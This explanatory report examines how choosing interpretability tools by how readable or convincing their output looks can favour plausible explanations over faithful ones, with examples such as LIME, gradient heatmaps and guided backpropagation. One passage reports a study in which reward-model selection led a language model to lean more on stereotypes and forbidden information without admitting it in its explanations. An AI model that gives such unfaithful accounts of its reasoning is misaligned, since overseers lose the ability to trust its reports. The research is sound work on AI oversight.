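# How choosing interpretability tools for readable output rewards plausible explanations over faithful ones

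## What makes an explanation of a neural network plausible or faithful

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines interpretability as the degree to which people can understand the inner workings of an AI model, including why it gave a particular output. The word also names the field of research that tries to improve this understanding. Programmers decide every step of ordinary software, but the developers of a neural network design only the training process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in almost all cases these developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn part of a network's workings into something a person can read, such as a coloured picture, a label or a paragraph of text. A readable output may still fail to convince people,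 and even one that convinces them may describe the network incorrectly.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. For a photograph, the input is the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the results on. Each sum, together with its rule, is a neuron. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is its activation. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer, such as "wolf" or "husky". During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to move the scores closer to the labels. Nobody decides what a given number in the middle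 layers should represent, and it may not represent anything that has a name.

Language models, the networks that produce text, work on the same principle. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network then outputs a score for every token that could come next.

Many tools rely on the gradient, which measures how fast one number in the calculation changes when another changes slightly. The gradient of the wolf score with respect to a pixel is how much the score rises per unit of added brightness in that pixel. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients for all the pixels together, working backwards from the score through the layers. Training already uses gradients to adjust the weights, so interpretability researchers can get them with almost no extra work.

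An interpretability tool takes a network, and usually one particular input, and produces a description meant for a person. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines this for attribution methods, a large family of these tools. An attribution method takes a network F, an input x made of n numbers, and a neutral baseline such as a black image. It returns n numbers, a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of the i-th input number to the output F(x). When the input is an image, colouring it by these numbers produces a saliency map, or heatmap. Other tools return a phrase describing a neuron, or several sentences about an activation. All of these outputs are claims about the network that can be false.

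### A wolf on snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on activations from an existing image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

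"Why Should I Trust You?" explains single predictions with LIME, the tool it introduced. LIME divides a photograph into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output for each altered picture. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the patches to those outputs, counting pictures closer to the original more heavily. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

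Two hypothetical heatmaps of a photograph of a wolf on snow, which this classifier labels correctly, illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. The first highlights the wolf's head and ears. It is plausible because it matches how a person would tell a wolf from a husky, but it misrepresents how the classifier works. The second highlights the snow. It is faithful to the classifier, but it looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know how the training photographs were chosen.

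### Legibility, plausibility and faithfulness

Legibility is how easily a person can understand a tool's output, whether or not the output is true of the model. The two wolf heatmaps are equally legible because each has one compact bright region. A map of ten thousand scattered specks would be much harder to read, even if every speck were correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the other two qualities their usual definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, after finding that many researchers conflated them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its readers. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. If the snow classifier were replaced with one that relies on the ears, the same heatmap on the animal would become faithful, while remaining just as plausible as before.

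LIME's design shows the trade-off that toolmakers usually acknowledge, between faithfulness and legibility. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the simple explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g departs from the model f in the neighbourhood π of the input, and Ω measures how complex g is, as a proxy for legibility. Neither term measures whether readers will believe the explanation.

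Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to judge an explanation or, with less effort, by computing how much it overlaps with the region that a person marked as important. The second method is common. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of the practice in explainable AI (XAI), cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that included some quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria in the review.

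The two measures can give different results, as in the wolf experiment. A heatmap that highlights the snow scores very poorly on overlap with the animal. But Ribeiro and colleagues showed their explanations to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing them, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. These students believed an explanation that looked wrong, but they had advantages that most readers lack. They knew about spurious correlations, and the ten predictions they saw included a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky".

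In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), training networks to produce more plausible heatmaps improved the heatmaps much more than it reduced the networks' reliance on shortcuts. The experiment used pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The training data contained planted shortcuts that tended to go with the right answer: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast. Some networks were trained with an extra penalty that pushed the heatmap onto the clothing. This raised the plausibility score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer helped by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background masked out raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

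### Faithful to what, and how far

"Reflects the process" is still an intuition, because there is no standard way to compare two reasoning processes. Jacovi and Goldberg went through the tests in use at the time and found three assumptions underneath them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A tool that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
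- A model decides alike on similar inputs if and only if it reasons alike on them. A tool that explains such decisions differently is then unfaithful too.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest. Heatmaps need this one.

They offer these as the field's working definitions without judging their merit. The definitions call for care because a classifier that relied on snow and one that relied on the animals could agree on all 20 training photographs. A photograph of a husky on snow would separate them. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require identical attributions for two networks only if the networks agree on all possible inputs. This rule is sensible for finding out which pixels mattered. It is less useful to Sharkey and colleagues, who study the mechanism inside a network, because two networks can reach the same answers by different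 steps.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. "It relied on the snow" is a good but incomplete account of the wolf classifier, because a pale background at the bottom of the image would have led to the same prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They argue that someone who looks long enough will find a counter-example to any method, so they see little value in proving that individual tools are not strictly faithful. They would rather ask how faithful a tool is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and when that is enough for practical use.

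The definition of faithfulness still has gaps. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement with some choices left open, and they prove that accepted measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Measures can also disagree about a single explanation. Suppose a photo shows a wolf with snow on both sides, either patch of snow is enough for the answer "wolf", and a heatmap marks only the left patch. Keeping only the left patch preserves the score, so the heatmap passes a test of sufficiency. Deleting the left patch also preserves the score, because the right one remains, so the heatmap fails a test of comprehensiveness, which looks for a drop. Which verdict to prefer depends on whether the heatmap was supposed to show *a* sufficient cause or everything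 the answer depended on.

A faithful explanation can also be misread. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), examines text classifiers made of two parts: a selector that highlights some words, and a predictor that receives only those words. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlights. For one such classifier, on film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The design allows the predictor to use the pattern of highlights as a code, which a person reading the highlighted words would not suspect, but this result does not prove that it did so.

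### Why nobody can simply check

A heatmap can't be checked against the true account of how the network reached its answer, because no such account is available; it is what the tool is meant to produce. Anyone with access to a network can print out every weight and activation, and that printout would be perfectly faithful, but it would contain millions or billions of numbers and explain nothing to anybody.

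Human judgment cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed it. Human annotations fail for a similar reason, since an outline drawn around the wolf in an image records how a person would classify the image, not how the model did. Even explanations that measurably help users may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the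 model's actual grounds.

Language models that explain themselves in fluent prose make this harder. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such explanations, cites studies in which people often found them persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that these explanations are hard to evaluate because the same ground truth is missing. They add that many of the older tools are impractical for these models because the models are so large and their owners keep them secret.

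The correct explanation is known when someone has rigged a network or built it by hand. Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow because they had put it there, and Sharkey and colleagues describe small networks whose weights people wrote themselves or compiled from a simple program. Ordinary networks pick up shortcuts that nobody planned. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it up. Researchers can't test for a shortcut like this until someone thinks of it, so for most networks they use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

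When a heatmap highlights the snow in a picture, either the classifier relies on snow or the tool is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, or either of these from side effects of altering the picture. In one of their images, of a cabbage butterfly, the attribution fell on the leaf as well as the insect. A score based on a box around the butterfly would mark that down, although the leaf may well have helped the network. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents a heatmap tool for models that answer questions about images, reports a similar case in which a model answered correctly but the map favoured the surface and lines of a sports court over the players. The paper interprets this as the model using different but adequate evidence. That may be right, but the correct answer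 doesn't prove it, because a faulty tool could highlight the court even if the model had relied on the players.

A very small network can show how a tool goes wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider one with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so a tool that measures importance by the gradient assigns none to the only input. A wolf classifier that relies on snow could behave the same way. Once a photograph contains plenty of snow, adding a little more doesn't change the output, so a gradient heatmap may show the region that decided the answer as dark. The error is obvious with one input, but a viewer looking at a heatmap of a hundred thousand pixels would find it reasonable for the snow to be dark.

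Readers can see at a glance whether an explanation is legible, and almost as fast whether it is convincing. Checking whether it is faithful takes slow, indirect work, such as running the tool on a network with nothing in it to find, or changing an input to see whether the output follows. This report examines the claim that this difference has shaped which tools survive. According to the claim, selection by researchers, reviewers and users, and through training objectives, has kept the tools whose output looked good and so favoured explanations that convince people over explanations that describe the model. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, calls these persuasive and descriptive explanations. Because the claim is about causes as well as results, showing that a popular tool is unfaithful would not be enough to support it, since the tool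 might be popular for reasons other than how its output looks.

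## How choosing tools by appearance can work against faithfulness

Herman's distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations depends on what the toolmaker optimises. Suppose a network has to be explained with a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, at most ten levels deep. A toolmaker using a descriptive strategy picks the tree that most closely matches the network's behaviour, while one using a persuasive strategy accepts a worse match for a tree that suits its readers better, perhaps because it is shorter or asks the questions they would have asked. Persuasion need not be dishonest, since even simplifying an explanation counts as a mild form of it.

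Herman used the distinction to make a prediction about the whole field. The argument has four premises:

- Tools differ in how well they suit human expectations and habits of thought, as well as in how faithful they are.
- People trust and understand an explanation better when it matches what they expected.
- Journals and conferences publish the tools that score best, and the rest drop out of sight.
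- Researchers imitate the published tools when they build new ones.

If all four premises hold, each generation of tools will fit human preferences a little better than the last, whether or not it describes networks any better. Herman's short position paper makes this prediction conditionally and presents no data. The premises imply that tools will become more appealing, but whether they also become less faithful depends on how appeal and faithfulness are related.

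Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give a reason to expect the pressure to be strong in this field. They describe the "seductive allure of visualization", in which a striking graphic produces a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. They use the bell curve to show how intuition can fail. In a thousand dimensions, nearly all of its mass lies in a thin shell far from the centre, like a soap bubble, but a reader who pictures a bell or a hill will expect most of it to lie near the centre, as it does in one dimension. Activations often have thousands of dimensions, so researchers who plot them in two dimensions risk the same mistake. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to "question their 'wow'" and to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

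### Four channels

Appearance can influence which tools survive in at least four ways, and none of them requires an intent to mislead.

The first is a researcher's own choice of settings and figures. Someone who tries several versions of a heatmap tool on the wolf photograph will naturally assume that the one with a crisp outline of the animal is the one that works, and put it in the paper. Leavitt and Morcos warn that judging pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and adds "researcher degrees of freedom", the many small decisions that can steer a study towards the result the researchers wanted.

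Reviewers and readers then choose among the finished papers. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, showed that this kind of choice can degrade methods even when everyone is honest. In their simulation of competing laboratories, those that published more had their methods copied more often, and over time the methods grew worse and false findings more common. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Their real-world example is statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011, average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and showed no sign of improvement, although statisticians had complained about low power for decades. This isn't evidence about interpretability, but it shows that a well-known flaw can persist for a long time even if no one defends it.

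If a benchmark scores heatmaps by their overlap with human outlines, toolmakers can tune their tools to human expectations automatically, without anyone looking at a heatmap. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* examined 16 heatmap tools on networks that grade brain tumours from MRI scans. The tools with the highest average plausibility also produced the largest share of "misleading explanations", meaning plausible heatmaps for wrong predictions. This is partly because the networks make the same errors whichever tool explains them, so a tool that moves all its heatmaps onto the tumour will do so even when the prediction is wrong. Such a heatmap can still be faithful, since a network can rely on the tumour and grade it wrongly.

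Training can also favor explanations that look good over faithful ones. Developers often tune a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of a human judge. It scores only the text of a response, without access to the computation behind it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested how this affects explanations. They asked a language model to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun, told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions, and had it explain its reasoning. They then drew 16 responses to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. With this selection, stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while responses that acknowledged the profession's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. To check that the profession affected the answers, they replaced it with a neutral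 word such as "person". The difference in stereotypical answers between the two versions was 7.6 percentage points without selection and 20.9 with it.

A second test gave less clear results. The prompt contained the solution to a maths problem and an instruction not to use it. Selection raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses admitting use of the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But the advantage from having the solution in the prompt shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so much of the gain probably came from better answers rather than more hidden copying. When Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on the reward model's preferences, reliance on the forbidden information increased in seven of eight comparisons without a matching increase in admissions.

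### How much selection can help or harm

A small model shows when choosing by appearance would damage faithfulness. The letters here are unrelated to those in earlier formulas. Let a tool's appeal be

L = F + A,

where F is its faithfulness and A is whatever makes it appealing for reasons unrelated to the model it explains, such as sharp edges or fluent prose. Suppose F and A are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero, F with variance 1 and A with variance 9. The variance of L is then 10, and its standard deviation is √10, about 3.16.

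If 20 tools compete and the field keeps the one with the highest L, the winner's expected L is about 5.9. This is because the largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of L is 3.16. F supplies a tenth of the variance in L, so the winner's expected F is a tenth of this total, or 0.59, and the other 5.31 is A. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule that selection divides its effect between the true goal and the noise in proportion to their variances.

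The winner is still more faithful than the average tool, even though most of its appeal has nothing to do with the network. But choosing by faithfulness directly would have given a higher expected F, 1.87. People may also trust the winner too much if they assume that its outstanding appearance means outstanding accuracy.

To cover other cases, rescale L and F so that each has variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them. The winner's expected faithfulness is then 1.87r. The example above has r = 0.32. If r were 0.8, the winner's expected faithfulness would be 1.49, and appearance would be a good guide. At r = 0, choosing by appearance is no better than choosing at random. At r = −0.3, the winner's expected faithfulness is −0.56, which is worse than choosing at random. Selection by appearance is therefore harmful only when r is negative, though it helps little when r is small and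 positive.

For r to be negative, F and A must be negatively correlated, and with the variances above, their correlation must be below −1/3. That could happen if toolmakers improved the look of an output by discarding information about the network, as guided backpropagation may do when it cleans up image heatmaps. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which studies what happens when people optimise a measure in place of a goal, proves that for normal distributions, increasing the measure always increases the goal if the goal varies more than the discrepancy between the two. Under that assumption, choosing tools by appearance can reduce faithfulness only if the tools differ more in irrelevant appeal than in faithfulness.

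Bell curves may be a poor model here, because faithfulness has a ceiling while a few tools may be extraordinarily attractive. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through a case where the goal is bounded and the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has a long tail of extreme values. Beyond a certain point in that case, stricter selection on the measure stops improving the goal, which levels off. Outcomes worse than a plateau are also possible. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score stopped rising as the reward model's score increased. It would have kept rising if independent bell-curve noise were the only problem.

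These numbers are all illustrative. Nobody has measured the variance of appeal across interpretability tools, and r may differ between kinds of tool, so we can only tell which situation holds by examining individual cases.

Some evidence suggests that r can be positive. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six tools that rank the words in a text by their importance to a classifier. They measured plausibility as agreement with GPT-4's rankings, after checking samples of these against a human researcher's. LIME and a related tool based on Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, did well on both faithfulness and plausibility. GPT-4's rankings also did surprisingly well on faithfulness, and on a task of sorting news posts by topic they scored higher than all the gradient and attention tools, although GPT-4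 had no access to the classifier's workings. Presumably the classifier relied on much the same words as a person would. A plausible explanation would be less faithful for a classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves. The tests may also have favoured LIME and the Shapley tool, because both they and the tests work by removing words.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) likewise found a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations written by language models, but cautions that the sample was small.

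### Judging an explanation by what one already believes

In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. "If all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly" is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats, which has a believable conclusion. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) investigated whether this bias distorts comparisons between explanation tools.

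Their first experiment had 123 participants, recruited online, who answered 35 questions each. For each one, they read a passage and a question, then predicted which words a language model would pick as its answer. One of the two models was fairly accurate. The researchers had trained the other to pick the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the ten words that mattered most according to either plain gradients or integrated gradients. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to fix known faults of plain gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. After each question, participants saw the model's actual answer so they could learn from their mistakes.

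| Share of correct predictions | No highlights | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Last-word model | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Without highlights, participants shown the last-word model gave the true answer 48% of the time, so they were still predicting what a sensible reader would say. Both tools helped a lot. Integrated gradients helped more on the accurate model, which is the usual test, but plain gradients helped more when participants could not rely on prior beliefs.

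In the second experiment, 48 participants compared highlights from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. When the choice was between the accurate model and the last-word model, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the last-word model with a mediocre one that behaved more sensibly, participants were right 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. About half of the comments on integrated gradients in this condition called the highlighted words irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients.

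González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients were the more faithful tool. If they were, experts might have made better use of the highlights. Either way, a toolmaker who ran only the usual test, with an accurate model, would have seen no sign that the ranking depended on the model's output matching its audience's judgment.

Newer studies have tested explanations in prose. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided 125 high-school graduates into five equal groups and gave each person eight hard science and maths problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group also saw the reasoning text R1 produced before answering, and another saw an argument for each answer that a different model had written afterwards. That argument could not draw on R1's internal process, yet participants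 said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning text. The reasoning text may not be faithful either, but a developer who went by these ratings would have kept an explanation from a model that had no part in producing the answer.

The effect on people's judgment was smaller. The arguments raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. The second increase, about four points, is too small to show that the arguments misled anyone. Another group saw points for and against each answer. They accepted fewer of the wrong answers (46.9%) and were slightly more accurate overall than those who saw the one-sided arguments, but they called the explanations helpful less often (72.4% of the time).

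*The explanation makes sense* (2026) studied people judging bias in news articles with AI help. Participants grew more confident after reading the AI's explanations, even when the AI disagreed with the reference labels. Explanations that pointed to explicit evidence in the article influenced participants most. Of the participants' comments, 35% agreed with the AI's reasoning and 8% strongly disagreed.

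Experts also respond to plausibility, though they may be harder to persuade. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours from MRI scans, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and heatmap. The surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. Plausible heatmaps may have persuaded them to agree, but a surgeon who had already reached the same diagnosis as the AI would probably also have rated its heatmap higher.

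### Should plausibility be a criterion at all?

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation tools. It compares judging a tool by plausibility to judging a telescope maker by whether the stars appear where the customer expected them. Training a network to rely on the features that people use may improve the network, but choosing a more plausible tool for an unchanged network only changes what people see of it.

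The paper also makes a mathematical argument about people who work with an AI. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, and the doctor accepts the AI's suggestion when the heatmap looks convincing and otherwise uses her own judgment. If heatmaps are equally convincing for right and wrong suggestions, and she accepts half of them, the pair will be right 85% of the time. However many she accepts, the pair can't exceed 90%, so the hospital would do at least as well using the AI alone, without explanations. The pair can be more accurate than either the doctor or the AI alone only if explanations are more convincing when the AI is right. If she accepted 90% of its correct suggestions and 30% of its wrong ones, and her own accuracy were the same on every kind of case, the pair would be right 93.8% of the time. On this view, plausibility is useful to the extent that it corresponds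 to something else that matters, such as whether the prediction is correct.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues more mildly that researchers should stop using plausibility as the only measure, because an implausible explanation, like the snow heatmap, may reveal an implausible mechanism.

The best objection to this argument is that an explanation nobody can read, such as a printout of every weight, is useless however faithful it is. Leavitt and Morcos accept that, all else being equal, an intuitive method is better than an unintuitive one. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that researchers should also judge explanations by whether people can act on them, since a faithful one may be too technical to support any decision. But it treats this as an addition to faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. It would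 also keep plausibility as a measure and improve it by allowing for several good explanations of the same decision and by asking experts as well as lay readers, since a doctor may notice a flaw in a medical explanation that impresses everyone else.

The reply justifies selecting for legibility, which is a weaker demand than plausibility. The snow heatmap, for example, is perfectly legible. The selection model also suggests that requiring legibility sacrifices little faithfulness if it is a minimum standard rather than the thing to maximise. If half of the 20 tools are unreadable, and readability is unrelated to faithfulness, someone who discards the unreadable half and takes the most faithful of the other ten can expect an F of 1.54. The expected F is 1.87 for the most faithful of all 20 tools and 0.59 for the most appealing.

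One of Herman's proposed remedies is to separate making an explanation faithful from making it readable. A toolmaker would first build the most faithful explanation that the chosen format allows, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and test it against the network without human judges. The toolmaker would then cut the tree to ten levels for human readers, and anyone could measure how much faithfulness was lost. This requires a way to measure faithfulness, which is the hard part.

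## Guided backpropagation and clean image heatmaps

A plain gradient heatmap looks like scattered specks, while guided backpropagation draws a clean outline of the object in the picture. Guided backpropagation is a well-studied candidate for the harmful case in the selection model, where a tool's output looks better because the tool discards information about the network.

### From specks to outlines

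*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which scores a class by a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network's score isn't a weighted sum, but it is approximately one for images very close to a given photograph, and the gradient gives the weights. The paper's map therefore shows the absolute value of each pixel's gradient, using the largest of the red, green and blue values.

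They tested these maps by using them to locate objects in a public competition. With five guesses per image, their entry was wrong on 46.4% of the test images. The winner, which had learned from marked object locations, was wrong on 29.9%. But their entry from the previous year had also learned from marked locations, and it was wrong on 50.0%. So the maps did contain information about where objects were, even though they were hard to read.

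In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built an image classifier without max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. They wanted to see what its upper layers had learned. An existing tool, Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet, runs a neuron's activation backwards through the network to reconstruct the part of the image that activated it. DeconvNet normally relies on a record of which position held the largest number in each neighbourhood. This network had no such record, and DeconvNet produced nothing recognisable for the upper layers.

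Guided backpropagation combines DeconvNet with the plain gradient. Springenberg and colleagues recommended it for its "sharper visualizations", and their evidence was a set of pictures that showed a striking difference in quality. They also said that it computes an "imputed" version of the gradient instead of the true one. They used the method to visualise what a layer had learned, which is a more modest goal than explaining why a network chose one class over another. Other researchers soon used it to explain classifications too, for example as part of Guided Grad-CAM.

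### What happens at a ReLU

The gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation differ only in how they handle a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let z be the sum a neuron computes on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the neuron receives a number R from the layer above that measures how much the score depends on the neuron's output. Each method either passes R further down or replaces it with zero.

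| Method | Sends R down if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 |

The gradient's condition is correct because a small change to an inactive neuron's sum has no effect on the score. The condition R > 0 has no such justification, and it discards every neuron that lowers the class score.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows the effect. Its input image has two pixels, x = (1, 0). Its four neurons have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each has a weighted sum of 1 and is active. The score for class A adds their outputs with the weights 1, 1, −1 and −2, and the score for class B uses −2, −1, 1 and 1. The two classes tie with a score of −1.

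To find the gradient, multiply each neuron's weights by its output weight and add up the results:

- Class A: 1·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) − 1·(1, 1) − 2·(1, −1) = (−1, 1)
- Class B: −2·(1, 1) − 1·(1, −1) + 1·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (−1, −1)

Brightening the first pixel lowers both scores equally, while brightening the second raises A's score and lowers B's, so only the second pixel determines which score is higher. If the second pixel rises from 0 to 0.5, A scores −0.5 and B scores −1.5.

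Guided backpropagation drops the neurons with negative output weights. For class A this leaves the first two neurons, which give (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). For class B it leaves the last two, which also give (2, 0). Both maps are copies of the input at twice the brightness. They highlight the pixel that can't separate the classes and show nothing at the pixel that does. DeconvNet also gives (2, 0), because all four neurons are active.

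The plain gradient map also has a weakness here. Simonyan and colleagues take the gradient's absolute value, which turns both gradients into (1, 1). Their map would still highlight the second pixel, but it would be the same for both classes.

### Why an untrained network gives back the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the copying in this example is typical. Their theorem concerns an untrained network with one layer of filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), followed by a ReLU and a layer that adds up the results into class scores. All the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. With enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image.

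The proof applies to each small patch of the image separately. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that are active on the patch and have a positive output weight. A filter is active if the angle between it and the patch, both treated as vectors, is less than 90 degrees. Random filters that meet this condition deviate from the patch equally in all directions, so in a large sum the deviations cancel and the total points in the same direction as the patch. Putting the recovered patches back in their places therefore reproduces the image.

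The class affects this calculation only through the output weights. In the plain gradient, positive and negative output weights are equally common, so the copies of the patch also cancel. The remainder looks like noise but depends on the chosen class's output weights. A noisy map is also correct for this network, because its weights are random. Guided backpropagation prevents the cancellation by keeping only the positive output weights. Each class then selects a different random half of the active filters, but every such half adds up to roughly the same picture, so the step that cleans the map also removes the information about class.

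DeconvNet produces noise in the same network because it also includes inactive filters, which point away from the patch. If the two-pixel network had two more neurons, with weights (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and output weights of 1, both would be inactive. The gradient and the guided map would stay the same, but the DeconvNet map would become (0, 0). Max-pooling mostly selects active filters, so in a network with max-pooling, DeconvNet also recovers the image, with some texture-like flaws.

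This effect depends on small filters, because it takes far fewer random filters to reproduce a small patch than a whole photograph. When Nie and colleagues connected each neuron to the entire image, 70,000 neurons gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

Training only partly changes the result. Trained filters respond to edges and other specific patterns, so patches without them drop out, and the map keeps the object's outline but loses the background. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, this filtering hardly depended on the class. For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed much more than the guided backpropagation or DeconvNet maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but barely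 affected the other two.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) observed that visual appeal had often guided the development of saliency methods, and proposed two tests that do not depend on how a heatmap looks.

For the weight test, they computed a map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random ones and computed the map again. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that explained the trained network should change. They usually randomised the layers in a cascade, starting with the one nearest the output and working down until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, the cascade had 17 steps. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

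The label test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, because shuffling destroys any relation between images and labels. A method whose maps look the same for this network and a properly trained one can't be explaining that relation. The test used small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

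They compared maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, which measure whether the maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, one using signed values and the other ignoring the signs. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with noise, and all four scores were close to zero.

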